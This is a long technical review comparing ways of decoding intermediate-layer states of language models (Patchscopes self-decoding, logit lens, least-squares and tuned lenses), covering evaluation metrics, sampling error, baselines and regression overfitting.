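To check whether self-decoding's lead depended on the choice of tokens in the prompt, Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the measurement on LLaMA2 with five randomly generated identity prompts of different lengths. The results were stable, particularly in the upper layers.

Stability is least surprising in the upper layers, because a state that enters at layer 38 of 40 has only two layers left in which to attend to the prompt. The choice of tokens could matter most at the lower layers, where the comparison with the lenses is also closest. A variation of a few points between prompts would hardly affect the near-doubling in the middle layers, but it could change which method is ahead around layer 10. This test covered only LLaMA2, so we don't know whether results for the other three models are equally stable.

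The experimenters also tried a prompt without any repetitions. It consists of padding tokens, which normally serve only to bring texts to equal length, followed by a single ordinary token:

"[PAD] [PAD] … [PAD] tok_k".

To keep any effects of position constant, the prompt had enough padding to put its last token at the same position as in the source text. For example, a state from position 60 was patched into the token after 59 padding tokens. Overall, this prompt seemed less effective than the identity prompt.

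This is some evidence that the content of the target prompt matters, and that running the remaining layers on an almost empty context is not enough. It is weaker evidence that the repetitions in particular help, because a long row of padding is very unusual input. It is unclear from the paper whether the patched position could attend to the padding. If so, the padding may have disturbed the later layers. Otherwise, the state could attend only to itself, which is also unlike ordinary text.

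Position is probably not the main reason for the difference. All four models represent position by rotating the query and key vectors, so attention depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. Moving a state from position 60 to position 20 therefore has little effect by itself, but it does change which tokens come before the state and how far away they are.

A more informative comparison, which the robustness tests do not include, would use an ordinary sentence on an unrelated subject as the target prompt. If "The committee will meet again on" worked as well as a list of repeated tokens, self-decoding would need only a normal context that doesn't interfere much. If it worked worse, for example by pulling predictions towards weekdays, that would suggest the repetition helps.

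They also leave the arrows in place. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) later used a version of the form "[A] [A]; [B] [B]; …; [?]", in which a copy directly follows each token. At the point where the experimenter reads the output, the pattern therefore continues with a repetition rather than an arrow. This might favour the current word over the next one in the lower layers, but the paper did not compare the formats on next-token prediction. It used the newer format to look for intermediate results of a computation, and it describes the original method as specifically designed to outperform the logit lens at predicting the next token.

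### Patching into a larger model

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also patched states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family, again with the identity prompt. They patched from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B and from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B. Both smaller models use hidden states of 4,096 numbers and both larger ones use 5,120, so the researchers learned affine maps between the layers of the two models to convert the states.

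If $B$ and $c$ are the learned matrix and bias for a given pair of layers, the reading becomes

$$q = D\big(F^{*}_{\ell^{*}}(B h^{\ell}+c;\,C_T)\big),$$

where $F^{*}_{\ell^{*}}$ stands for the layers of the larger model above the patch at layer $\ell^{*}$. This combines the two approaches that the main benchmark compares, since it has a trained map like the least-squares lens and further layers of computation like self-decoding. It also gives up the advantage of needing no training.

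Precision reached up to 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. These are the best results from a large set of layer pairs. Vicuna has 1,280 possible pairs, since the smaller model has 32 layers and the larger one has 40, and Pythia has 1,152. The results show that the conversion can work well for at least one pair, but not how well it works from a typical layer.

Precision was higher along the diagonal, where source and target layers correspond, and patching into an early layer of the larger model seemed the most effective. For a state from a late layer, the first pattern favors a late target layer, while the second favors an early one. Both effects are probably present, because a state is easier to convert to a layer that does similar work, and an earlier target layer leaves the model more computation to correct the map's errors.

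The scores of 0.7 and 0.8 aren't directly comparable with those of ordinary self-decoding, so they don't show whether a second model makes decoding better or worse. Within one model, precision reaches 1.0 at the last layer by construction, but this isn't guaranteed across two models, because the affine map makes errors even on a last-layer state. The report of the experiment also gives no lens scores for the same pairs of models. Its conclusion is therefore only that a larger model can decode information from a smaller related model.

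Whether the larger model decodes better seems to depend on the model family. In the experiment on describing named entities, patching states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B generally gave better descriptions than keeping them in the 7B model. With Pythia, the smaller model already gave better descriptions than the larger one, and patching into the larger one helped less.

### Released code and later studies

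Ghandeharioun and colleagues released code for the next-token and cross-model experiments and a script that downloads text from the Pile. The paper describes Vicuna as a version of the original LLaMA, but the code's instructions build it from Llama 2 by adding a file of weight differences from StableVicuna, a related chat model released by CarperAI. Such a file gives the intended model only when added to the weights its makers started from. If CarperAI started from the original LLaMA, the instructions would produce a damaged model. Anyone who wants to repeat the Vicuna experiments has to resolve this discrepancy first. It may only be a mistake in the instructions, and it doesn't affect the other three models.

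The obvs library has a separate implementation, which includes a class for the identity prompt and functions for computing precision and surprisal. The library uses GPT-2 by default, and its documentation contains no benchmark results.

There appears to be no published independent repeat of the next-token benchmark on newer models. Later work has used Patchscopes on such models, but for other tasks. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tested two Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, along with a Llama 2 chat model, on the colours of objects. For example, a source prompt might be "Here is a purple banana". The experimenters patched the state of "banana" into a question with two colour options, such as "The color of x is yellow or purple?", and counted how often the model answered with the colour from the source text. This measures whether a patched state can override the model's usual association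 between an object and a colour. A model could do well on this test even if self-decoding recovered its next token poorly, or the other way round.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), a study of lenses, describes Patchscopes as a training-free readout that complements trained lenses. This description doesn't change the 2024 ranking. The evidence that self-decoding beats both lenses from layer 10 upward still comes from one research group and from models released between 2021 and 2023 with at most 40 layers.

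## What precision and surprisal can show

Precision and surprisal use only a decoder's top token, so self-decoding could have the lead that Ghandeharioun and colleagues report and still give a worse estimate of the model's full distribution.

### What the two scores leave out

Suppose the model's final distribution for the Eiffel prompt is "Paris" 0.6, "the" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.1. The table compares three hypothetical decoders. Surprisal and KL divergence are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

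| Decoder | "Paris" | "the" | "Lyon" | Precision | Surprisal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 | hit | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| Hesitant | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | hit | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Narrow miss | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | miss | 1.20 | 0.06 |

The first two decoders get the same scores, although one gives "Paris" a probability of 99% and the other 40%, because surprisal depends on the model's probability for "Paris", not the decoder's. The third decoder comes closest to the model's distribution but ranks "the" just above "Paris", so it does worst on both of the benchmark's scores. KL divergence ranks the third decoder first and the overconfident one last, because the overconfident one gives almost no probability to "the", while the model gives it 30%.

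Both rankings can be right because precision and KL divergence measure different things. The settling layer depends only on the top token, so precision is a reasonable score for finding it. Estimating how sure the model is at layer 12 requires the whole distribution, which KL divergence takes into account. However, a decoder can have a poor KL divergence mainly because its confidence is too high or too low. Dividing all its logits by a single number at each layer would largely correct this without changing the top token.

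### The floor of surprisal and the cost of a miss

Even a perfect decoder scores 0.51 in this example. Over $N$ examples, the lowest surprisal that any decoder can reach is

$$S_{\min}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\max_v p^{L}_i(v).$$

This floor depends only on how confident the model is. An example adds 0.01 if the model's top token has a probability of 99%, and 2.30 if that probability is 10%. Every decoder's surprisal curve reaches the floor at the last layer.

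The floor cancels out when we subtract one decoder's surprisal from another's on the same model, but it distorts percentages. With a floor of 1.0, a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 is a 25% reduction, yet it removes half of the surprisal that a better decoder could avoid. The floor also makes raw values from different models hard to compare. Subtracting it solves both problems and leaves $\log\big(\max_v p^L(v)/p^L(\tilde t)\big)$ for each example, which is zero for a hit and 0.69 for answering "the" in the Eiffel example.

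A wrong guess adds little surprisal when it is a common word. Suppose there are 100 prompts with distributions of this shape, each with a different place name in the lead. One decoder always outputs "the", which gives it a precision of zero and a surprisal of 1.20. Another outputs the right place name for 60 prompts, and for the other 40 it outputs a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. Its precision is 60%, but its surprisal is 3.07, so by surprisal alone it is much worse than the decoder that ignores the prompts.

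Precision also has the reverse problem of giving no credit for a partly correct answer. In an example from Yom Din and colleagues, BERT had to fill in the word after "aldridge had shoulder surgery in". Their converted state from layer 12 of 24 gave "2009" as its top token, while the final layer gave "september". The decoder had correctly predicted a date, but its answer gets the same precision score as "cyclist" would.

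Near misses like this are common. In the early layers of GPT-2, the fitted matrix had a Precision@1 of 28–45% and a Precision@10 of 62–82%, so roughly half or more of its misses were tokens that the model ranked between second and tenth. Some of these may reflect real progress towards the answer, but others may be words such as "the", which are among the ten most likely tokens in many contexts.

In the benchmark, self-decoding had higher precision and lower surprisal than both lenses from layer 10 upward. Its lower surprisal therefore cannot come only from spreading probability over many tokens, because that would have given it lower precision than the lenses.

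### Measures of the whole distribution

KL divergence could rank the benchmark's decoders differently. Self-decoding runs on a prompt with a strong pattern of its own, so some probability may go to tokens that continue the pattern. Suppose it reproduces the model's distribution perfectly except that 30% of the probability always goes to an arrow. For the Eiffel prompt, "Paris" falls to 0.42 but remains the top token, so both of the benchmark's scores are as good as they can be. The KL divergence, however, is $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36 nats, more than three times that of the hesitant decoder in the table. KL divergence would favour a proper tuned lens, since the lens's training minimises it.

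Top-token agreement and KL divergence don't always improve together. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) used both measures on protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words. Agreement with the final prediction was often fairly high in early layers and stayed stable through much of the network, but KL divergence fell clearly only towards the end. Protein models choose among about twenty amino acids, so agreeing on the top one is far easier than it is for language models, and the gap between the measures may be smaller for text.

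Belrose and colleagues evaluated the tuned lens with neither precision nor surprisal. Their main measure was perplexity, which uses the probability that the decoder gives to the token $x_{t+1}$ that actually comes next in the text:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log q^{\ell}(x_{t+1})\Big).$$

Perplexity takes the decoder's confidence into account, but it compares the decoder with the text rather than with the model. A lens that reproduced a model's mistake would have a high perplexity on that token. Over a large sample, if the next tokens occur about as often as the model predicts, the average of $-\log q^\ell$ is the entropy of the model's distribution plus the KL divergence. The entropy is the same for every decoder, so perplexity and KL divergence then rank decoders in the same order.

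The other measure, bias, is the KL divergence between the model's mean distribution over all positions and the decoder's. It detects a decoder that favours certain tokens everywhere. The logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes. Averaging the distributions cannot increase KL divergence, so in those layers the logit lens must have diverged from the model by at least 4 bits (2.8 nats) per token on average. A low bias shows much less, because a decoder that ignores the prompt and always outputs the model's mean distribution has zero bias.

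No output score can show whether a decoder relies on the same features of the hidden state as the model does, so Belrose and colleagues tested this separately. They found the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then removed the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's (a rank correlation of 0.89).

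Measuring bias would be especially informative for self-decoding, because it would reveal arrows and other text carried over from the identity prompt into the predictions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report no measure of the whole output distribution, so their evidence does not show that self-decoding recovers that distribution better.

### Does "slightly better" survive sampling error?

For a precision $p$ measured on $n$ examples, the 95% margin of error is

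$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With the benchmark's 2,000 examples, a precision of 10% has a 95% margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. This matters mainly for the tuned lens's slight lead in the first ten layers. Suppose that in one of those layers the tuned lens is right in 220 cases and self-decoding in 200, or 11% against 10%. If the two methods had been tested on different texts, the margin of error for the difference would be 1.9 points, and a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

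But the decoders saw the same texts, and a paired test can use this. It ignores the cases where both are right or both are wrong. If $b$ is the number of cases that only the trained lens gets right and $c$ the number that only self-decoding gets right, McNemar's test compares

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

with 1.96. The same lead can then be significant or not, depending on how much the hits overlap.

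| Overlap between the decoders | Only trained lens right | Only self-decoding right | Lead in points | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same hits | 40 | 20 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Mostly different hits | 160 | 140 | 1.0 ± 1.7 | 1.2 |

Testing ten layers in each of four models also makes 40 comparisons, and chance alone would make about two of them look significant. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, raises the threshold for $z$ to about 3.2, which even the first row does not reach. This correction is too strict here because neighbouring layers give closely related results. It would be better to average each text's result over the ten layers and then resample the texts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the logit lens and tuned lenses in a similar way. It used the same 100 prompts for both and resampled whole prompts 1,000 times,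 so that segments of one prompt stayed together.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't describe any confidence intervals or significance tests for their next-token scores, though they used a paired t-test with a Bonferroni correction in another experiment, on extracting attributes such as a country's currency. Yom Din and colleagues used 3,000 sentences and gave 95% confidence intervals for surprisal but not for precision.

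Whether the trained lens's lead is real depends on its size, which the text of *Patchscopes* does not give. At this level of precision, a three-point lead would be large enough to trust even without pairing, but a one-point lead in a single layer would not.

*Darkness Visible* measured the logit lens and the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens. In the first four layers of its 12-layer model, the tuned lens led by an average of 6.3 points, and scores were around 10% or less. If the tokens were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.1 points. A gap that large would also be clear with 2,000 examples. However, the study seems to have scored predictions against the actual text, since even the final layer scores only 39%, so we can't use its gap to estimate the gap in the benchmark.

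Sampling error also reflects only the choice of test texts. Results vary with the identity prompt and with the examples used to fit the least-squares lens, and a larger test set would not reduce that variation.

### Baselines that remove the context

A precision of 10% could mean a state already reflects much of the source text, or none of it. Three baselines would help distinguish these cases.

The simplest baseline is to guess the same token every time. If the model's top token is a comma in 6% of the examples, a decoder that always answers with a comma has a precision of 6%. Early layers often decode to frequent tokens, so a low precision is hard to interpret without this baseline. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of whether models plan rhymes in advance, compared its probes with a word-frequency baseline and found that the probes did no better in the hardest settings.

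Another baseline is the identity prompt with nothing patched into it, which helps detect answers that come from the prompt. Its full distribution is more informative than its precision. A fixed prompt always produces the same output, so its precision can't exceed that of the best constant guess, but its distribution shows which tokens the prompt makes likely before any state is patched in. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports that the prompt does introduce bias, and corrects for it by measuring how much patching changes each token's probability from this baseline.

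The most informative baseline would keep the current token and change everything before it. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", one would take the layer-12 state of "in" from an unrelated text, such as "She was born in", decode it, and check the result against the model's prediction for the Eiffel prompt. Any remaining hits would come from what usually follows "in" and not from the tower. If $\mathrm{Prec}_\ell$ is the ordinary precision at layer $\ell$ and $\mathrm{Prec}^{\text{swap}}_\ell$ the precision with swapped states, then

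$$G_\ell=\mathrm{Prec}_\ell-\mathrm{Prec}^{\text{swap}}_\ell$$

is the part of the score that depends on the earlier text.

This matters most in the earliest layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the state at the first layer encodes little more than the current token's identity. If the trained lens has a slight lead only because it has learned which tokens commonly follow others, that lead would remain when the states came from unrelated texts, and $G_\ell$ would be about the same for all the decoders.

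The swapped state carries some context of its own, since "She was born in" may make a year likely as the next token. This could push the baseline below what the token alone would achieve, so averaging over several unrelated texts for each token would be sensible.

No one appears to have published results for any of these baselines on the next-token benchmark. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran only one control, a padded prompt. It leaves the source state unchanged, so it does not test how much the source text contributes to a hit.

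Experiments on other tasks show that such controls are practical. *Where's the Plan?* transplanted the state of one rhyme word into a prompt with a different rhyme word and counted how often the model then rhymed with the transplanted word. The rate reached 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. It was close to zero at every layer when the transplant was instead a vector of zeros or a state from the same position in a sentence about the weather. The weather sentence had a different token at that position, so this control removes the rhyme word along with its context.

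*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to isolating a single word. It combined hidden states to solve analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen", and had a trained model describe the resulting vector in words. To check that "queen" did not come from the third word, "woman", alone, it also decoded that word's state by itself. When the third word's state never produced the answer, 77–82% of the combined vector's descriptions still did. At later positions in the prompt, this held only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, while the smaller models' answers depended partly on the third word.

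A different control, informative for other Patchscopes, removes the hidden state and keeps the source text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* used it on six attribute tasks, such as naming a country's currency. Given only the text and the question, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time on average, against 38% for the Patchscope. This control would be useless for next-token prediction, because a model given the source text makes its ordinary prediction and scores 100%.

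## How the trained baseline was built

The benchmark's trained competitor is a least-squares lens, not a tuned lens of the kind that Belrose and colleagues trained. Following Yom Din and colleagues, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted its matrix and bias for each layer by solving

$$\min_{A,b}\ \sum_{s}\big\lVert A h^{\ell}_s+b-h^{L}_s\big\rVert^2,$$

where $s$ runs over the 10,000 training passages. The published tuned lens has a different objective, KL divergence, and learns from thousands of times as many tokens.

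### Close to the final state, but the wrong token

A mapped state can lie near the final state and still give a different top token. In an invented example, the final state is (20, 1). The first coordinate adds equally to the scores of "Paris" and "the", while the second raises "Paris" and lowers "the", so the final state predicts "Paris". The state (20, −0.5) predicts "the" even though its squared distance from the final state is only 2.25, while (16, 1), at a squared distance of 16, still predicts "Paris".

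An unrestricted regression fits each coordinate of the final state separately, so fitting coordinates that don't affect the prediction doesn't reduce its accuracy on those that do. A trade-off arises only if the matrix has a limited rank, meaning that it must represent the state in fewer dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* reports that on GPT-2 Small, cutting a full tuned-lens matrix down to its closest approximation of rank 64 raised the final-layer KL divergence by 54%. A matrix trained for KL at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens.

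A full matrix can go wrong by averaging. If an affine map can't tell which of several final states will follow, it minimises squared distance by predicting their mean, which may favour a token that none of them favours. Suppose two prompts look alike to the map at layer 12, but one ends at (3, 0) and the other at (0, 3). Let the unembedding rows be (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "London" and (1.2, 1.2) for "the". Ignoring normalisation, the first state favours "Paris" and the second favours "London", but their mean, (1.5, 1.5), favours "the", with a logit of 3.6 against 3 for each city.

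| State | "Paris" | "London" | "the" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First final state (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | Paris |
| Second final state (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 3.6 | London |
| Least-squares answer (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | the |

The least-squares answer is wrong for both prompts. Minimising KL divergence instead reproduces the average of the two output distributions, which gives "Paris" and "London" 46% each and "the" 8%, so the top token is right about half the time. The state that produces this average is (−4.27, −4.27). Its squared distance from either final state is 71, compared with 4.5 for the mean of the two final states.

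The two objectives converge when the map is accurate enough. If $e$ is the error in the normalised state, "Paris" stays ahead of every other token $v$ as long as

$$\lVert e\rVert<\frac{\text{lead of "Paris" over } v}{\lVert w_{\text{Paris}}-w_v\rVert}.$$

This is most likely in the last few layers. In earlier layers, where the map leaves larger errors, the choice of objective can change many of the top predicted tokens.

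Some evidence also favours squared distance. *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (2024) reports a toy experiment that adjusted one hidden state to match another over 100 steps of gradient descent. Minimising squared distance ended with a lower KL divergence than minimising KL directly, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions. The paper explains that KL becomes enormous when the adjusted state gives almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the target, which makes the optimisation unstable. However, the adjusted state could match its target exactly, so both objectives had the same perfect solution and differed only in how quickly they approached it, whereas a lens on an early layer has no perfect solution. The experiment therefore suggests that KL training can go badly, but it doesn't show that least squares is the better target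 for a lens.

### Two examples per coefficient

To predict one coordinate of LLaMA2's final state, the regression estimates 5,120 coefficients and a bias from 10,000 examples. That is about two examples per coefficient, so it will fit a lot of noise.

We can calculate the damage under idealised conditions. Suppose the hidden states follow a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and each coordinate of the final state is a linear function of them plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Even the best possible map then has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. If the $n$ training states form the rows of a matrix $X$, the fitted coefficients scatter around the best ones with covariance $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$. The average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$, and $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ averages $d$ for a new state $x$, so the expected squared error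 on new data is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

The bias term barely changes this. For LLaMA2, Vicuna and Pythia, all with 5,120 dimensions, the factor is $1+5120/4879\approx2.05$. For GPT-J, with 4,096 dimensions, it is about 1.69. So in the three larger models, overfitting adds about as much squared error as the best affine map would have. Their error on the training examples would be only $(1-5120/10000)\sigma^2\approx0.49\sigma^2$, so a good fit there would not rule out overfitting.

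The fitted map's squared error is an estimated 2.05 times that of the best affine map. At any layer where the best affine map explains less than 51% of the final state's variance, the fitted map would therefore predict the final state worse, on average, than a constant guess. This is probably true of some early layers. Yet the least-squares lens came out slightly ahead in the benchmark's first ten layers, so either the estimate is too pessimistic or the fitted map often gets the top token right despite a large squared error.

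The estimate could be too high or too low. Correlations between dimensions don't affect it, but real hidden states aren't Gaussian. Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance of the states from there on. The relation between layers isn't linear either, so the "noise" includes everything later layers do with the context, and its size varies between texts. A least-squares solver may also drop directions in which the states hardly vary, which would reduce the effective number of dimensions. With 2,000 directions in use, for example, the factor would fall to 1.25, but the fit would lose whatever the discarded directions could have predicted. The calculation also concerns squared error, which doesn't translate into precision at any fixed rate.

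The number of training examples is also uncertain. Cheng and Antonello (2024) reused the Patchscopes code to read predictions from intermediate layers in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*. They give the KL objective in their appendix, but explain that the code calls a direct least-squares solver, `numpy.linalg.lstsq`, on 8,000 sequences from the Pile. The solver matches the formula in *Patchscopes*, but that paper reports 10,000 training examples. Cheng and Antonello validated on another 2,000 sequences, so they may have split a sample of 10,000 themselves. Alternatively, the released code may differ from the version used for the results in *Patchscopes*. If the benchmark also used 8,000 examples, the factor for its larger models would be 2.78.

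Other fits of the same kind give some idea of how much this matters in practice. Yom Din and colleagues fitted their maps on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, but their largest model has only 1,600 dimensions. In *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, Seshadri (2024) repeated the procedure with 9,000 sentences on larger models, including Llama2-7B, which has as many dimensions as GPT-J.

| Regression | Dimensions | Examples | Expected error relative to the best map |
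|---|---|---|---|
| Yom Din and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 9,000 | 1.22 |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, GPT-J | 4,096 | 10,000 | 1.69 |
| Seshadri, Llama2-7B | 4,096 | 9,000 | 1.84 |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, larger models | 5,120 | 10,000 | 2.05 |
| The same models with 8,000 examples | 5,120 | 8,000 | 2.78 |

In Llama2-7B, Seshadri compared the full map with much smaller ones that pass the state through only 40 dimensions. These have about 2% as many parameters, so they should overfit far less. The full map still had higher precision and lower surprisal (which Seshadri defines the other way round, as the decoder's surprise at the model's top token). The smaller maps that included a normalisation step beat the logit lens through at least the first half of the network. So a factor of 1.84 doesn't make a least-squares map useless. But 40 dimensions is a severe restriction, and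 the result doesn't show how much better the full map would have been with ten times the data.

Comparing the errors on the training and test examples would be a direct check. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for its own trained lenses and found little difference at any layer, in models of several sizes and families. Under the idealised conditions above, the test error of the benchmark's larger maps would be about four times their training error.

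### What regression achieved in smaller models

Regression worked well where data was less scarce. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the maps of Yom Din and colleagues beat the logit lens by more than 20 points of Precision@1 up to layer 44. In BERT, the logit lens scored close to zero in the first ten layers, while the maps matched the final prediction in over a quarter of cases from layer 3 onward. A human annotator judged the top five tokens for 50 sentences at every layer of BERT and found 85.4% of the maps' tokens grammatically plausible, compared with 52.8% for the logit lens.

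The maps also worked fairly well on other text. When the experimenters swapped the maps fitted on Wikipedia with those fitted on news articles, precision fell by 5.5% and 8% in a 24-layer GPT-2 and hardly changed in BERT. These drops show roughly how much the least-squares lens gains from being fitted and tested on the same collection of texts, and the gain is small compared with a near-doubling of precision.

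Yom Din and colleagues note that their regression needs much less computation than training a tuned lens, and say that comparing the accuracy of the two would be valuable. Belrose and colleagues also left that comparison for later. So the studies that introduced the two methods don't show how much accuracy the benchmark loses by substituting one method for the other.

### The tuned lens as published

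Belrose and colleagues trained each lens on 65.5 million tokens, about 6,500 times the benchmark's 10,000 examples. A regression on that many independent examples would have an error within 0.01% of the best map's. Tokens from one document aren't independent, but overfitting would still be negligible. Training started from the identity matrix and included a small penalty on large weights, two safeguards that the regression in *Patchscopes* lacks. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. The evaluation used another 16.4 million tokens.

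On the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. Its readings also varied less between models trained independently. On one passage run through GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even with the model's last layer added to the decoder, while the tuned lens gave sensible predictions well before that. On BLOOM, too, the logit lens still did worse than the tuned lens with the last layer added.

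The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, and on other models it was sometimes as useful as the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues checked whether examples whose predictions settle at a late layer of Pythia 12B are also learned late in training. The tuned lens showed the stronger correlation on 8 of 11 tasks and the logit lens on the other three. But the logit lens was erratic, with a correlation of −0.34 on one task where the tuned lens had 0.59. They also used the lenses' readings to detect prompts with a malicious instruction added. Detection with the tuned lens was almost perfect on five of nine tasks, though the logit lens did better on science questions.

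The plain logit lens has mostly done poorly on newer models. On four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, *Surrogate Fidelity* found that the lens's output came within 0.1 nats of the final distribution only in the last one to three layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens of web text, with a different optimiser from the one Belrose's group used. Its scores for Pythia correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from the lens that group released, so the method seems robust to such changes. On geography questions in a Qwen model, the tuned lens raised the score at the last layer from 0.002 to 0.576, but it didn't fix a similar problem in Gemma. The study also used the lenses to choose the layer at which to add a steering vector to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states. For this purpose, the tuned lens matched the logit lens on only one family of tasks.

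KL training can also do harm when the goal isn't to predict the final output. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the hidden states of image patches in language models that accept images, and measured how interpretable the resulting words were. The tuned lenses scored worse than the logit lens in three of four models and only 1.8 points better in the fourth. In one model they helped in the early layers but lowered the score by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. Training used only 1.15 million tokens, and a lens trained to predict the next token can't be expected to name what is in an image patch.

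### Consequences for the ranking

In the benchmark, self-decoding beats a least-squares lens fitted to about two examples per dimension. The benchmark doesn't include a tuned lens trained by the published method. That lens would very likely score higher than the least-squares one, because it avoids most of the overfitting and its training target is closer to what the benchmark scores. The trained lens's slight lead in the first ten layers would then probably grow, and self-decoding might not overtake it until after layer 10.

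The result for the middle layers is harder to predict. However well it is trained, an affine map can't retrieve a fact that later layers have yet to supply, so self-decoding may well still do better there, though by a smaller margin. The comparison would have been fairly easy to make, because Belrose and colleagues had already trained lenses for Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, two of the benchmark's four models. They had also found that a lens trained on LLaMA still worked on Vicuna, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of additional KL divergence.

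Self-decoding reached its scores without any training data. A full set of trained lenses for LLaMA2 has about a billion parameters, and someone has to choose the texts to fit them on. With self-decoding, a researcher can read a newly released model at once, and no choice of training text can bias the result. The logit lens shares this advantage, which is shrinking as lenses become easier to train. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* cut peak memory on GPT-2 Small from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes by computing KL over only the 256 most likely tokens, and its low-rank maps made it feasible to train 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If a widely used model already has a released lens, a new user doesn't need to train one.

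## Measurements in the first third of the network

Every decoder did badly in the benchmark's first ten layers, roughly the first third of its models. A better decoder would help there only if the states already determine the prediction. If the model has not yet gathered the information it needs from the context, every method must fail, though one may score slightly higher because it favors common tokens. Studies of the tuned lens and the newer Jacobian lens offer some evidence on whether these early states determine the prediction.

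### Ten common tokens at the first layer

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lenses released by Belrose's group to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random word boundaries, read the top token at every layer, and grouped these tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of its text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among these ten, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those first-layer tokens differed from the model's final prediction. When the lens's top token was outside the hundred most common, the final prediction was almost always different.

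These figures imply a first-layer precision of about 15% (a fifth of 75%), plus perhaps a few percentage points from tokens ranked 11th to 100th. A decoder that always predicted "the" might do almost as well. The ten most common tokens make up a third of final predictions, so this decoder would reach 15% if "the" accounted for nearly half of that third.

Correct predictions in the early layers are mostly function words and punctuation. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, both with 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first become the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so at nearly layer 20. One-token answers to factual questions appear at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3, so a tuned lens would usually find an answer such as "Paris" well after the first third of the network. The figure for determiners may be too early, because a lens that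 outputs "the" for every input in its first layers will seem to have predicted it early whenever "the" is correct.

Results on reasoning tasks are similar. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used short family stories that end with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". In models with up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens gave high probability to words for family relations only from about two-thirds of the way through the network. They preferred the logit lens to the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close a state was to a readable answer, and a trained lens partly predicts what later layers will do.

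### The model's guess or the lens's

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model itself makes statistical guesses in its early layers, because it has gathered little context and retrieved few facts by then, so overall token frequencies are the best basis for a prediction. But if a state contains little about the next token, training will also lead the lens to output overall frequencies, whether or not the model represents those frequencies.

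Suppose a lens gives the same distribution $q$ for every prompt. If $p_i$ is the model's final distribution for prompt $i$ and $\bar p$ is the mean of these distributions over $N$ prompts, the lens's training loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q)=\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

Only the last term depends on the lens, and it is zero when $q=\bar p$. The best constant prediction is therefore the model's average output, in which common tokens have the highest probabilities.

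A tuned lens can store such an answer in its bias vector. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) makes a similar argument about a model's output layer. A bias there adds the same amount to a token's logit in every context, so it is a natural place to store the token's overall frequency. Trained models seem to use it this way. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) cites work by Kobayashi and colleagues in which output biases shift predictions towards corpus frequencies.

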